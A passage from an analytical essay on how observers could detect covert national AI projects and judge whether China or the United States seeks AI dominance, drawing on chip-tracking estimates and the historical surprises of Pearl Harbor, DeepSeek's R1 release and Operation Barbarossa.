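Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for data centres. More than 80 per cent of data-centre power goes to work other than AI, so inspectors searching building by building would spend most of their time on irrelevant sites, including some that run governments' classified networks. Chips come from very few suppliers: three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, one makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors. A state that wants a large covert project has to get its chips from somewhere in this supply chain, where sellers keep records.

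Those records already account for most chips. According to Epoch AI figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers using public sources have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the rest went to China, and the other 3.4 million went to small known companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of these too, leaving around a million untraced. The largest possible hidden cluster would then have roughly a million chips, if one project gathered all the untraced ones.

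An observer may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI has identified data centres holding only 15 per cent of the 20.2 million, partly because it looked only for large and well-documented ones. The registered owner may also no longer have the chip. In one case that journalists investigated, a Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites.

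Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses cases like this to estimate how many chips reached China in breach of American export controls. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. One started from chips that went missing outside China and allowed for false allegations and undiscovered cases, giving a median of about 530,000. The other multiplied the number of sellers in the Chinese grey market by what each seemed to sell, giving about 700,000. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 and a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

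The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumed between 10 and 80 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. In its median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power. At the upper end of the interval, an analyst who counted only legal imports and domestic production would have missed more than half of that computing power.

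Chip smuggling does not by itself show that a state is running a covert project. Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, and around 70 to 100 distributors advertised them more or less openly in 2024. One broker arranged a $120 million order for a maker of electrical appliances. If Beijing had been running a secret crash programme, it would probably have wanted priority for scarce chips, so a market in which an appliance company could outbid others is evidence against such a programme in those years. The evidence is weak because a government could buy chips quietly without interfering in the market.

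It's also hard to establish which chips a laboratory used. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, says it did not train its models on illegally imported chips. *Strategic Snapshot*, a collection of articles on China from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, points out that outsiders cannot check this because DeepSeek has not published its training code.

### How much could go missing before a deal

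The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has produced the most detailed estimate of what a state could hide. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), the United States and China agree to keep nearly all AI chips in data centres that both can inspect. The obvious way to cheat would be to set chips aside before the agreement began. The project estimates that if China spent a year doing this competently, and the United States carried out its own part competently, China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 per cent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

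The scenario's world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so even these small percentages correspond to between 200,000 and 2.8 million. In the scenario, the covert project has around 500,000, not far below what xAI, a leading American laboratory, had at the end of 2025.

Whether that is dangerous depends on how quickly such a project could progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, rounds the hidden share to 1.5 per cent and reports the scenario's calculation that a covert project would need more than a decade to give China a decisive strategic advantage. The reasoning is that computing power is a key driver of AI progress and the covert project would have very little of it compared with everyone else. That estimate could be much too long if someone found a way to train powerful systems with far fewer chips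 and the idea reached the covert project.

These numbers are estimates of what China might get away with under a future agreement, not of whether it is hiding chips today. Some earlier claims about hidden Chinese computing were far too high. The estimate also concerns unambiguous evidence. American analysts might have strong suspicions long before they had such evidence, and would then have to decide whether to act on them.

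### Why research is harder to find than hardware

A state could also seek an advantage through better methods, and satellites cannot detect most research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study by Peter Barnett of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips, which fit in a single server. Satellites already become unreliable at detecting clusters more than a thousand times larger, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight chips.

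A state may not be able to hide all of its AI research. Engineers at the leading laboratories report that many ideas which work in small experiments fail in big ones, and that some of the most important innovations help much more at large scale. A state would therefore need more chips to be sure of its ideas, and it would also need more to run enough copies of a finished system to make use of it. How far computing power limits AI research is still disputed. If ideas need large tests, a secret programme should become visible as it approaches success. Otherwise, outsiders may see nothing until the programme is ready to train or use its final system.

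The people who do the research are easier to follow. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of how many people matter to progress at the frontier, and most of them publish papers, attend conferences and change jobs. A secret project can sometimes be detected when researchers stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. An observer could make a similar inference if a group of well-known AI researchers stopped publishing at the same time, although today many would have joined a company that doesn't publish.

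This source of evidence will get worse as AI systems take over research. Scher argues that once they can do most of it, a secret project will need computing power but hardly any human experts, so an observer will have fewer people to notice, recruit or interview.

### Messages and informants

Hardware and publications can suggest that a state has a covert project, but to find out what it is, other states have usually needed to intercept communications or talk to someone involved. Intercepted communications can show which ministry is behind a purchase, and financial intelligence can detect hiring or chip rentals. Human sources can describe what happens inside a building that has only been photographed from above. Scher reviewed 28 ways of checking that nobody was doing forbidden AI research and judged that whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective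 against covert projects.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the large number of people involved in past AI projects is a reason for optimism, because any of them might reveal a violation. They counted 287 credited contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini, and these figures leave out many builders, maintenance staff and suppliers. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence services rather than its own inspections. But Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of all these methods unclear, because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

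The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long loyalty and fear can keep people silent. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons and then expanded its work on them, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed vaccines and other civilian products. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme. Western governments were suspicious. Satellites had photographed some of the sites, and in 1979 an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts argued for years about whether to believe them.

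In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. American and British officials who visited several sites in 1991 saw equipment that made little sense for medicine, but their hosts had a civilian explanation for most of it. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and confirmed how large the effort had been. The programme employed many times more people than have been credited on any AI model, yet it kept its main secret for about fifteen years. Insiders revealed it after photographs and an anthrax leak had failed to settle the question.

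A Chinese or American AI project would probably be harder to keep secret than Biopreparat was, since its staff could have worked abroad and would have friends in rival companies. But its defectors might reveal less. Fermenters that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, so outsiders needed Biopreparat's defectors, who had helped make the weapons, to tell them what the bacteria were for. An engineer training a general-purpose AI system may have no idea what the country's leaders plan to do with it, so even a perfectly placed defector might be able to describe only what the system can do, not its intended use.

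### Whether Beijing is racing

China's visible AI programme is enormous, and experts who read the same official documents disagree about its purpose. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that Chinese policymakers do not aim to achieve artificial general intelligence. In Chan's account, they want to use AI as a general-purpose technology to speed up many industries and services, as China's 2017 AI plan and its more recent "AI Plus" programme set out to do. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge similarly argued in 2025 that American talk of a race with China to superintelligence went well beyond the evidence about China.

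Others see a plan to win. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the business intelligence firm Strider and the Washington think tank SCSP, describes "a state-directed campaign to dominate global artificial intelligence". Its evidence includes a government target for AI computing capacity in 2025 and the finding that 88 of 856 entities had ties to the Chinese military, the defence industry or organisations under sanctions. Analysts who think general intelligence is central to Beijing's strategy can also cite official support for the companies pursuing it. One article in the Jamestown Foundation's collection describes decades of policy support for technology companies in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based.

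In its March 2025 annual threat assessment, the US intelligence community took a position between these. It judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030, which is a claim about leadership rather than dominance.

Each side can read most of the main exhibits its own way.

| Evidence | As part of a bid for dominance | As economic policy |
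|---|---|---|
| The 2017 plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 | A deadline for overtaking the United States, with talk of a first-mover advantage | An industrial target like those China sets for many technologies |
| The Politburo's call in April 2023 to attach importance to *tongyong rengong zhineng* | A commitment to artificial general intelligence | A commitment to general-purpose AI, which the same words can mean |
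| "AI Plus", which aims to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030 | A way to build the industrial base for military power | The real priority, since it rewards use and not the most powerful model |
| A national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan, launched in 2025 | One visible part of much larger state support | Around $8 billion, a tenth of what Microsoft alone planned to spend on AI data centres that financial year |
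| Military ties among the entities building AI infrastructure | Civilian growth that the army can draw on | About one entity in ten, with no such tie shown for the rest |

The Politburo's phrase is the clearest example of evidence that can be read in two ways. Chinese has a single common term for "general artificial intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and the phrase itself doesn't show which is meant, so a translator has to choose. An analyst who already thinks that Beijing wants AGI will read it as a declaration of that goal by the country's top leaders, while a sceptic will read it as a remark about chatbots and the businesses they might help.

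Budgets have the same weakness. A small central fund could mean that AGI isn't a priority, or that the money comes through local governments, state banks and the companies themselves. Observers would learn more from how the money is divided. A government racing to build one supremely capable system should be concentrating chips and researchers in one or two projects, while a government that wants AI in factories and hospitals should be spreading them widely. What outsiders can see so far is closer to the second pattern, with chips going to many buyers, local governments backing their own favourites, and several laboratories competing. This evidence fits Chan's reading better, at least for the visible programme.

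This is less reassuring than it may seem. Officials who have no interest in AGI now could become interested quickly if American laboratories seemed about to build it, and the chips and power stations would already exist. The founders of several Chinese laboratories also say openly that they want to build AGI, so Beijing could take over a programme that one of them had started. Even a clear decision to race would not show that Beijing sought dominance, because a state that feared American dominance would race too.

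Anthropic explains its focus on China by calling the Communist Party the regime "most able" to use advanced AI to entrench authoritarian rule, and by listing what the Party already does with the technology, including censorship, repression and hacking. This is good evidence of how Beijing might use a large advantage over people it already governs or spies on, but weaker evidence that it is seeking an advantage over everybody.

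### How American policy looks from Beijing

A Chinese analyst who applied the same methods to the United States would find statements of ambition more easily. An executive order of January 2025 made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and the AI Action Plan that followed in July called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". No Chinese document in the table is so blunt. An American analyst who found either sentence in a Politburo speech would probably present it as leading evidence of China's intentions.

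The analyst should still ask how often American officials talk about "dominance". The same administration has a council for "energy dominance", by which it mostly means producing and exporting a lot of oil and gas. American politicians commonly use the word to promise voters success. Such statements deserve some weight, because officials who repeat an aim may come to hold it, but much less than a literal reading would give them.

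Proposals for a national project are more specific. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the commission's report from that year, found that the United States led the world in AI models, total computing power and cloud services. A reader in Beijing might wonder why a country that was already ahead needed a crash programme. The motive could be defensive, since the commission also described China as working aggressively to catch up on chips, but pursuing such a programme from a leading position looks a lot like seeking a lead that no one can close.

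*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a privately written proposal, goes further by calling for a secure national project tied from the start to counterintelligence work that "disrupts similar projects by adversaries". If a government adopted that as policy, its conduct would match two of the more telling indicators of dominance-seeking, sabotaging competitors and planning to shut down their work. But a private proposal and a commission's advice to Congress are not government policy. They are evidence that the idea circulates among people officials listen to, which makes it a possible plan, well short of a decision.

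In November 2025 a US executive order launched the Genesis Mission, which uses AI and the national laboratories to speed up scientific research, and compared its urgency and ambition with the Manhattan Project's. Building AGI is not among its stated goals. A suspicious analyst could call the scientific purpose a cover story, as vaccine work was for the Soviet biological weapons program Biopreparat, and could test that suspicion by looking for chips. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* considers a national training run that would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than fifty times what 100,000 H100s draw, and finds that power would be unlikely to delay it for long. Chinese satellites would be very likely to detect construction on that scale, but analysts could easily confuse a government project with a commercial one.

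Unlike speeches, export controls cost American companies sales. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted which AI chips China can buy, and IFP, a Washington think tank, describes the Trump administration's strategy as denying China powerful AI computing. To Beijing, a state that withholds a rival's most important input looks as if it wants a permanent lead. American officials would answer that they want to keep the chips from the Chinese army. A state that only feared being dominated would also have reason to impose these controls.

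These readings are easier to tell apart by how the United States behaves when the controls cost it money. IFP argued that letting China buy Nvidia's H200, a chip from the "Hopper" generation, would depart substantially from the strategy of denial. Eighteen of the twenty most powerful publicly known clusters at the time relied mainly on Hopper chips. Epoch AI noted that the controls had loosened on paper by April 2026. A government determined to gain a decisive advantage through AI would be unlikely to let its main rival buy chips that good, so the loosening is evidence against a settled American plan for dominance, or at least against one that the whole government shares. The loosening would also be expected if people in the government who want dominance kept losing arguments to people who want exports.

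Sales to friendly countries are harder to interpret. Sharing technology is usually evidence against a wish to dominate, but an exporter that can still cut its customers off gains power over them. The administration has promoted exports of American chips and software, and supported very large data centres in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* warns that without good governance and "sustained U.S. leverage" such projects could end up American only in a technical sense. A Chinese analyst would want to know who could switch the data centres off.

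In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks, as Lawfare described in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Concern for safety could explain both measures, since testing would require early access and a government worried about dangerous models would want the power to stop them. Seeking dominance could also explain them, since they would let officials see new capabilities before any other state and decide who else got them. To help tell these explanations apart, an observer could ask which agencies receive the models, whether they may use them for anything except testing, and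 whether Congress or outside auditors can check. The first question matters most, because sending models only to a testing institute would support the safety explanation much better than also sending them to the people who plan cyberattacks.

Even Americans who openly want a longer lead give different reasons for it. IFP has recommended extending the American lead so that the country has more time and leverage to manage the risks of AI systems that automate AI research. Both reasons fit a developer that wants to lead for the sake of safety, but a state seeking dominance would also want leverage. A Chinese reader has no way to see whether a future president would care about the time or the leverage.

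Based on declared aims and restrictions alone, the case against Washington is at least as strong as the case against Beijing. An analyst who finds one convincing and dismisses the other is probably relying on a prior view of the two governments. That view may be justified, since how a state treats its own citizens and neighbours is relevant evidence, but the analyst should state and defend it. The comparison should also allow for differences in openness. The United States publishes its commissions' reports, debates its policies in Congress and has a press that prints what officials would rather hide. Beijing can therefore collect many more alarming American statements than Washington can collect Chinese ones, even if the two governments want the same thing.

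Washington and Beijing would each reveal more by how they responded to a limit that bound them equally and that each could check. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify such rules with confidence, but much of the equipment does not exist yet or has never been tested against a serious attempt to defeat it. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring AI computing without other countries' cooperation. Until somebody builds tools that both sides trust, either government could refuse such a limit by pointing out, correctly, that nobody can check the other's compliance.

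## Pearl Harbor and picking out the evidence that matters

By the end of November 1941, American leaders correctly expected Japan to go to war within days, but hardly any of them expected it to attack Hawaii. On 7 December Japanese carrier aircraft bombed the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, and 2,403 people on the American side died. Investigators later found much evidence in the government's own files that seemed to point to the attack. Historians still argue about whether officials had enough evidence and failed to sort it, or never had the evidence they needed. The answer matters to anyone watching an AI developer, because sorting evidence carefully only helps if some of it is useful.

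### What American officials had

American codebreakers could read Japan's diplomatic messages, which they code-named Magic, but not its naval codes. ibiblio's *Naval Intelligence and Events Preliminary to the Attack*, part of a Navy inquiry, explains that they followed Japanese warships almost entirely by traffic analysis, working out who was transmitting and from where without reading the messages. To protect Magic, Washington showed it to very few people. Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, and General Walter Short, who commanded the army in Hawaii, mostly got warnings based on Magic rather than the messages themselves.

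| Evidence | Who had it before the attack | How they read it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo's final deadline of 29 November for a deal, after which "things are automatically going to happen" | Roosevelt and senior officials in Washington | War was close |
| Tokyo's requests to its Honolulu consulate for the positions of ships in Pearl Harbor | Army and Navy intelligence in Washington | Nothing out of the ordinary |
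| The "war warning" of 27 November, which expected a Japanese move against the Philippines, the Malay peninsula or Borneo | Kimmel and Short | The attack would come in the western Pacific |
| The disappearance of four Japanese carriers from radio traffic | Kimmel | They were probably in home waters |
| A fourteen-part message ending negotiations, with orders to deliver it at 1 p.m. on 7 December | Roosevelt and a few senior officials | War was imminent, but nobody knew what the hour meant |
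| A large flight of aircraft on radar at 7.02 that morning | Two privates and a lieutenant in Hawaii | American bombers were arriving from the West Coast |

The requests for ship positions look the most damning now. In September Tokyo had asked its consul to divide the harbour into five areas and report which ships were in each. In a message that the Navy translated on 3 December, Tokyo asked for reports at least twice a week because relations with the United States were so critical. In another, available on 5 December, it asked for reports even when no ships had moved. But Japanese officials were also asking about ships and aircraft at Manila and Seattle, and the head of naval intelligence later testified that Japan had a reputation for collecting every scrap of information. *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), the Central Intelligence Group's digest of the congressional investigation,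 reports that the committee thought the messages showed a particular interest in the fleet's base and that Kimmel and Short should have had them, but did not think they amounted to a plan for bombing.

Evidence was also missed because people assumed that someone else was dealing with it. The Army ordered Short to carry out reconnaissance, but he knew that the Navy had taken over that job and assumed it was doing it, so he reported only his precautions against sabotage. According to the Department of Defense's *Advancement of Rear Admiral Kimmel and Major General Short* (1995), apparently nobody in the War Department noticed the omission. In early December Kimmel learned that Japanese diplomats were destroying their codes, but he did not think this vital and did not tell Short, who later said that the news would have affected him more than anything else. Kimmel had some reason for his view,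 since a government may burn its codes because it fears an attack as well as because it plans one, and he knew that his own Navy Department had ordered outlying American posts to destroy theirs.

In Time's *Pearl Harbor Fireside Scene*, a naval officer who was in the room recalled that Roosevelt read the first thirteen parts of Tokyo's last message on the evening of 6 December and said, "This means war." By the next morning, the Americans also had the last part and the instruction to deliver the message at 1 p.m. in Washington, which was 7.30 a.m. in Hawaii. The Navy had no Japanese translator on duty that Sunday, so it sent the instruction to the Army and may have lost several hours. General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, then sent a warning to Hawaii. Army radio could not get through, so the warning went by commercial cable, and Short's staff decoded it about four hours after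 the attack.

The radar contact was the last chance to recognize the attack before it began. Privates Joseph Lockard and George Elliott detected the aircraft 137 miles north of Oahu and reported them to the information center, where Lieutenant Kermit Tyler was on his second day of training. According to the National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site*, Tyler knew that a flight of B-17 bombers was due and told the operators not to worry. The Navy had also attacked a submarine close to the harbour early that morning, but nobody connected the two reports.

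### Signals and noise

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter gave the best-known explanation of why officials failed to anticipate the attack in her 1962 book, *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*. She called a piece of evidence that pointed to the attack a signal, and the irrelevant or conflicting material around it noise. Jervis's signals are things an actor does to create an impression, but Wohlstetter's include things Japan was trying to hide. The CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor* quotes her as attributing the failure to "a plethora of irrelevant" materials, not a lack of relevant ones.

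Her main point is that anyone could pick out the signals after the attack, because by then everyone knew what they were signals of. Before it, each one was "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings". Officials had already been through three alerts that year, in June, July and October, without an attack. They were also receiving a flood of reports about the war in Europe. The few who saw Magic had to read it quickly and hand it back, and each assumed the others had understood it the same way. No person or agency ever had all the signals at once.

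Much of the evidence that distracted officials from Hawaii was accurate. They had good evidence that Japan was about to attack in South-East Asia, and it did attack the Philippines and several other places on the same day as Pearl Harbor. The war warning was therefore mostly correct. Once officials had a convincing explanation for Japan's preparations, they had less reason to ask whether Japan was also preparing something else.

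In February 1941 Kimmel wrote that a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor was possible, and in March two air commanders there described how a fast raiding force might arrive without warning. But Washington's last-minute lists of likely targets all left out Pearl Harbor. By December hardly anyone was asking whether Japan might attack the harbour, and without that question in mind, a reader would not recognise a report about its berths as a signal.

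Officials also misjudged what Japan could do. The raid required a fleet to cross about four thousand miles of ocean unseen and drop torpedoes that would work in shallow water, on a scale nobody had tried. In *Pearl Harbor*, an article for CIA analysts, Northridge blames a stereotype of the Japanese as people who "could imitate but not innovate". Many Americans believed a story that British intelligence had let Japan steal faulty blueprints, and that the warships built from them had capsized at launch. Yet foreign military observers in China had watched the Japanese army and its aircraft perform well for years. Northridge probably gives the stereotype too much of the blame, because the people who wrote the war warning plainly took Japan seriously as an enemy. But the stereotype does help explain why they expected landings in Asia, which Japan had carried out before, and not a carrier raid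 on Hawaii.

Northridge reports that on 5 December an American professor with no access to secret information told an audience that Japan would probably attack that weekend and would almost certainly raid Hawaii to protect its main assault on the Philippines. That weekend, well-known experts at a conference in the Midwest agreed that the United States was unlikely to fight in the Pacific. The professor's reasoning was good, but we remember his forecast because it came true, and nobody has counted the equally confident forecasts that didn't.

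### Whether better sorting would have been enough

Wohlstetter's critics think she overestimated the evidence. Kahn (1991), in *The Intelligence Failures of Pearl Harbor*, and Levite (1987), in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprise*, argue that the United States lacked specific intelligence about the attack, so even perfect sorting would not have revealed it. Japan's diplomats did not know about the raid, so reading their messages could not disclose it. The Japanese navy held the plans, the Americans could not read its codes, and the strike force kept radio silence. The NSA, whose predecessors did the codebreaking, similarly writes that any investigation of the disaster would reveal as much about what Americans didn't know as about what they did.

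Levite compares Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later. By then Navy codebreakers in Hawaii had learned to read parts of the main Japanese naval code. The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* describes how they worked out that Japan was planning a major attack on Midway, where American aircraft sank four Japanese carriers. Many of the same people did much better once they had better evidence. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the evidence, because after Pearl Harbor American admirals also accepted that Japanese carriers might appear somewhere unexpected.

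The critics seem right that nobody could have predicted the raid with confidence. The best piece of evidence, the request for ship positions by area, gave no date and did not mention aircraft. The positions would also have been useful to a saboteur, or to a naval staff that wanted to know how quickly the fleet could put to sea. Some evidence was missing because Washington had not processed it. Washington had too few codebreakers and linguists, gave diplomatic messages priority over military ones, and had not translated several important messages when the attack came, so more sorting would not have helped with those.

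But Kimmel and Short could have taken precautions without a confident prediction. Suppose officials had put the chance of a raid on Hawaii at 2 per cent, and that Tokyo was three times as likely to ask for detailed ship positions if it was planning one. The requests would have raised the chance to about 6 per cent. A raid would still have been unlikely, but the fleet was valuable enough to justify moving ammunition closer to the guns and keeping fighters ready to take off in minutes instead of hours. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books argues that the diplomatic decrypts would not have helped Kimmel, but that Washington should have told him about the five areas.

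The Department of Defense reached much the same conclusion in 1995. It found that the commanders knew enough that they should have been more vigilant, and that different choices might not have prevented the attack but could have reduced the losses. Wohlstetter's account is therefore better at explaining why Hawaii was so badly prepared than why nobody saw the raid coming. To foresee the raid, the United States would probably have needed to read Japan's naval codes or find the carriers.

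### DeepSeek's surprise in January 2025

American officials had a smaller surprise on 20 January 2025, when the AI company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. R1 performed about as well as the best comparable model OpenAI had released. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) quotes a report in The Cipher Brief that senior policymakers in both the Biden and Trump administrations "professed to have been surprised", along with many leading AI developers.

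DeepSeek had published most of the relevant evidence itself, in English. In February 2024 it described the training method it would later use for R1. In May it described V2, which was cheap to run because it used only about a tenth of its parameters for each word. V2's low price set off a price war among Chinese AI companies. In November DeepSeek let the public try an early version of R1, two months after OpenAI previewed its own reasoning model. In December it published a paper on V3, the model on which it built R1, reporting that the final training run had used 2,048 Nvidia chips and cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments.

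Outsiders could also read about the company's chips and staff. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before American export controls began in October 2022. Chinese business journalists reported this in 2023, and DeepSeek described the cluster in a paper in August 2024. In November 2024 the chip analyst Dylan Patel wrote that the company had more than 50,000 newer Nvidia chips, although outsiders could not confirm the number. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company mostly hired recent graduates and doctoral students from Chinese universities, and that nobody on the V2 team had come back from abroad. The newsletter ChinaTalk published an English translation that November.

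Some Americans had noticed. Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, wrote about V2 within days of its release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter in 2024 that Chinese AI models would become as familiar as Chinese drones and electric cars. They read AI papers professionally, and officials could have read their work for free.

American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* argues that many American observers believed, against the available evidence, that China could not make AI breakthroughs of its own. They thought either that it lacked the chips or that its companies could only copy. The belief about copying is almost exactly the stereotype that Northridge found in 1941. The belief about chips was more reasonable, because the export controls did restrict what DeepSeek could buy. But observers who measured progress by chips had little reason to study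 a paper about using fewer of them.

There was also noise in the evidence. In 2023 and 2024 several Chinese laboratories claimed that their new models matched American ones. One of them, 01.AI, founded by the well-known investor Kai-Fu Lee, at first attracted more attention abroad than DeepSeek did, but by early 2025 01.AI had stopped trying to train the largest models. An official who had read every announcement by mid-2024 might well have picked the wrong company. They could still have concluded that some Chinese laboratory would probably produce a good reasoning model soon after the Americans did, and DeepSeek's preview in November should have made clear which one.

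Officials who said they were surprised may have had analysts who were not. The Cipher Brief inferred that American intelligence agencies had not followed up their initial research with a warning, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the agencies gave no warning or gave one that nobody remembered. Many people who had ignored DeepSeek's papers then misread them, treating the $5.6 million as the whole cost of building the model, although the V3 paper had expressly said it was not. Officials would have been less surprised in January, and probably less alarmed, if they had read the papers beforehand.

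DeepSeek illustrates Wohlstetter's problem better than Pearl Harbor does, because the overlooked evidence was in the public V2 paper rather than in coded naval messages. To avoid a similar surprise, an observer could write down a specific possibility, such as a Chinese laboratory matching the best American reasoning model within six months, and assign someone to look for evidence of it. Without that possibility in mind, a reader could easily have taken the V2 paper for clever engineering by a company short of chips.

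All this evidence was about capability. An official who had read every paper and counted every chip would have known in 2024 that DeepSeek might soon come close to the American leaders, but not what it or the Chinese government would do if it overtook them. Liang said he wanted to build artificial general intelligence and share the results, and DeepSeek did let anyone download R1. But such openness from a company that is behind its rivals is only weak evidence against a hidden aim of dominance.

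In 1941 Americans knew from Magic, their decrypts of Tokyo's diplomatic messages, that Japan was ready to fight, but they underestimated what its navy could do. Outside observers of AI developers have roughly the opposite problem, since they have nothing comparable to Magic. The closest thing so far, the OpenAI founders' emails, became public seven years late. In judging who secretly wants dominance, observers are therefore mostly in the position Kahn and Levite describe, where the decisive evidence is missing and sorting the rest more carefully won't supply it.

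## Barbarossa and allowing for deception

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 in Operation Barbarossa. By the time Moscow issued its first order to counterattack, the Germans had taken every bridge on the border rivers from the Baltic to the eastern Carpathians, according to *The World Will Hold Its Breath*, a chapter of an American military history. Unlike the fleet that attacked Pearl Harbor, which had crossed an ocean unseen, the German army had been gathering along the Soviet border for months, and Stalin knew it was there. The attack surprised him because he had accepted a false explanation for the army's presence.

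### What Moscow could see

The history site Weapons and Warfare puts the invasion force at 3 million or more German soldiers and half a million from Germany's allies, with 3,600 tanks and 2,700 aircraft. Filipp Golikov, the head of Soviet military intelligence, thought Germany had 120 to 122 divisions facing the Soviet Union and about the same number facing Britain, but there were 154 German divisions in the east. His figure was only about a fifth too low, but it suggested that the German army was split evenly between two enemies, which made it look much less like an army about to invade one of them.

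Barton Whaley, an American scholar of deception, listed 84 separate warnings that probably reached Soviet intelligence, according to *Codeword Barbarossa* (Stine, 1974), a review of his book. *What Stalin Knew* (Steury, 2006) mentions another count of 87. Warnings came from spies in Berlin and in the German embassy in Moscow, from Richard Sorge, a Soviet agent in Tokyo, and from the British and American governments. A Soviet colonel flew along the border and reported that the German army was poised to invade. On 21 June, German merchant ships left Riga before they had finished loading.

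These counts make the evidence sound clearer than it was. In April, Sorge wrongly reported that Germany would attack after the war in Europe had ended. Soviet sources had named at least fourteen dates or periods for the invasion, nearly all of which had passed. Some of those reports may have been right when the agents sent them, because Germany had first planned to be ready by 15 May and then postponed. In *Soviet Intelligence on the Eve of War, 1939-1941*, Czak (2014) finds that the reports were muddled and easy to discount until the confusion cleared at the beginning of June. Czak thinks it was probably too late by then for the Soviet Union to react without Germany noticing.

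### Three explanations for one army

Germany couldn't hide 3 million men, so it gave innocent explanations for their presence. German sources first spread word that the troops were on manoeuvres for Operation Sea Lion, the planned invasion of Britain. Hitler may have told Stalin this himself. David Murphy, a retired CIA officer, found two letters from Hitler to Stalin in published Russian sources. In them, Hitler says he has moved troops east to protect them from British bombers and to conceal his preparations for invading Britain, and promises "on my honor as a head of state" not to attack. Nobody has established that the letters are genuine. Steury finds them hard to dismiss, while a reviewer for HistoryNet complains that Murphy's brief discussion raises more questions than it answers.

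The second explanation was that Germany, which was at war in the west, wanted protection in case the Soviet Union attacked it from behind. This was plausible enough, since the Soviet Union had about 170 divisions near the border.

Both stories became harder to believe as the army grew. The third story was that Hitler was preparing to threaten the Soviet Union and demand concessions, though he planned no such ultimatum. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, told indiscreet British contacts that he had personally drawn up the list of demands. Joseph Goebbels's propagandists spread a rumour that Hitler would ask for a 99-year lease on Ukraine.

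### How the ultimatum story worked

A government that wants to extort concessions needs an army big enough to frighten its victim. Stalin would therefore have expected the same build-up whether Hitler meant to bargain or to invade, so counting divisions could not help him tell which.

The story also explained the warnings. A blackmailer wants the victim to think that war is close, so the invasion talk that a spy reported hearing from officers in Berlin could be part of the pressure. Many Soviet intelligence reports predicted both war and blackmail. If Hitler could get what he wanted by blackmail, he had no need to fight. Even the predicted invasion dates that had passed without an attack looked like evidence of bluffing.

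Stalin expected Hitler to present demands and negotiate before attacking, as Stalin had done with Finland in 1939. As long as no demands arrived, he could believe that he still had time. He also had a reason to avoid precautions, because a Soviet mobilisation might spoil the negotiations or give warlike German generals an excuse to attack. His troops stayed out of their firing positions, and he let German reconnaissance planes fly over them.

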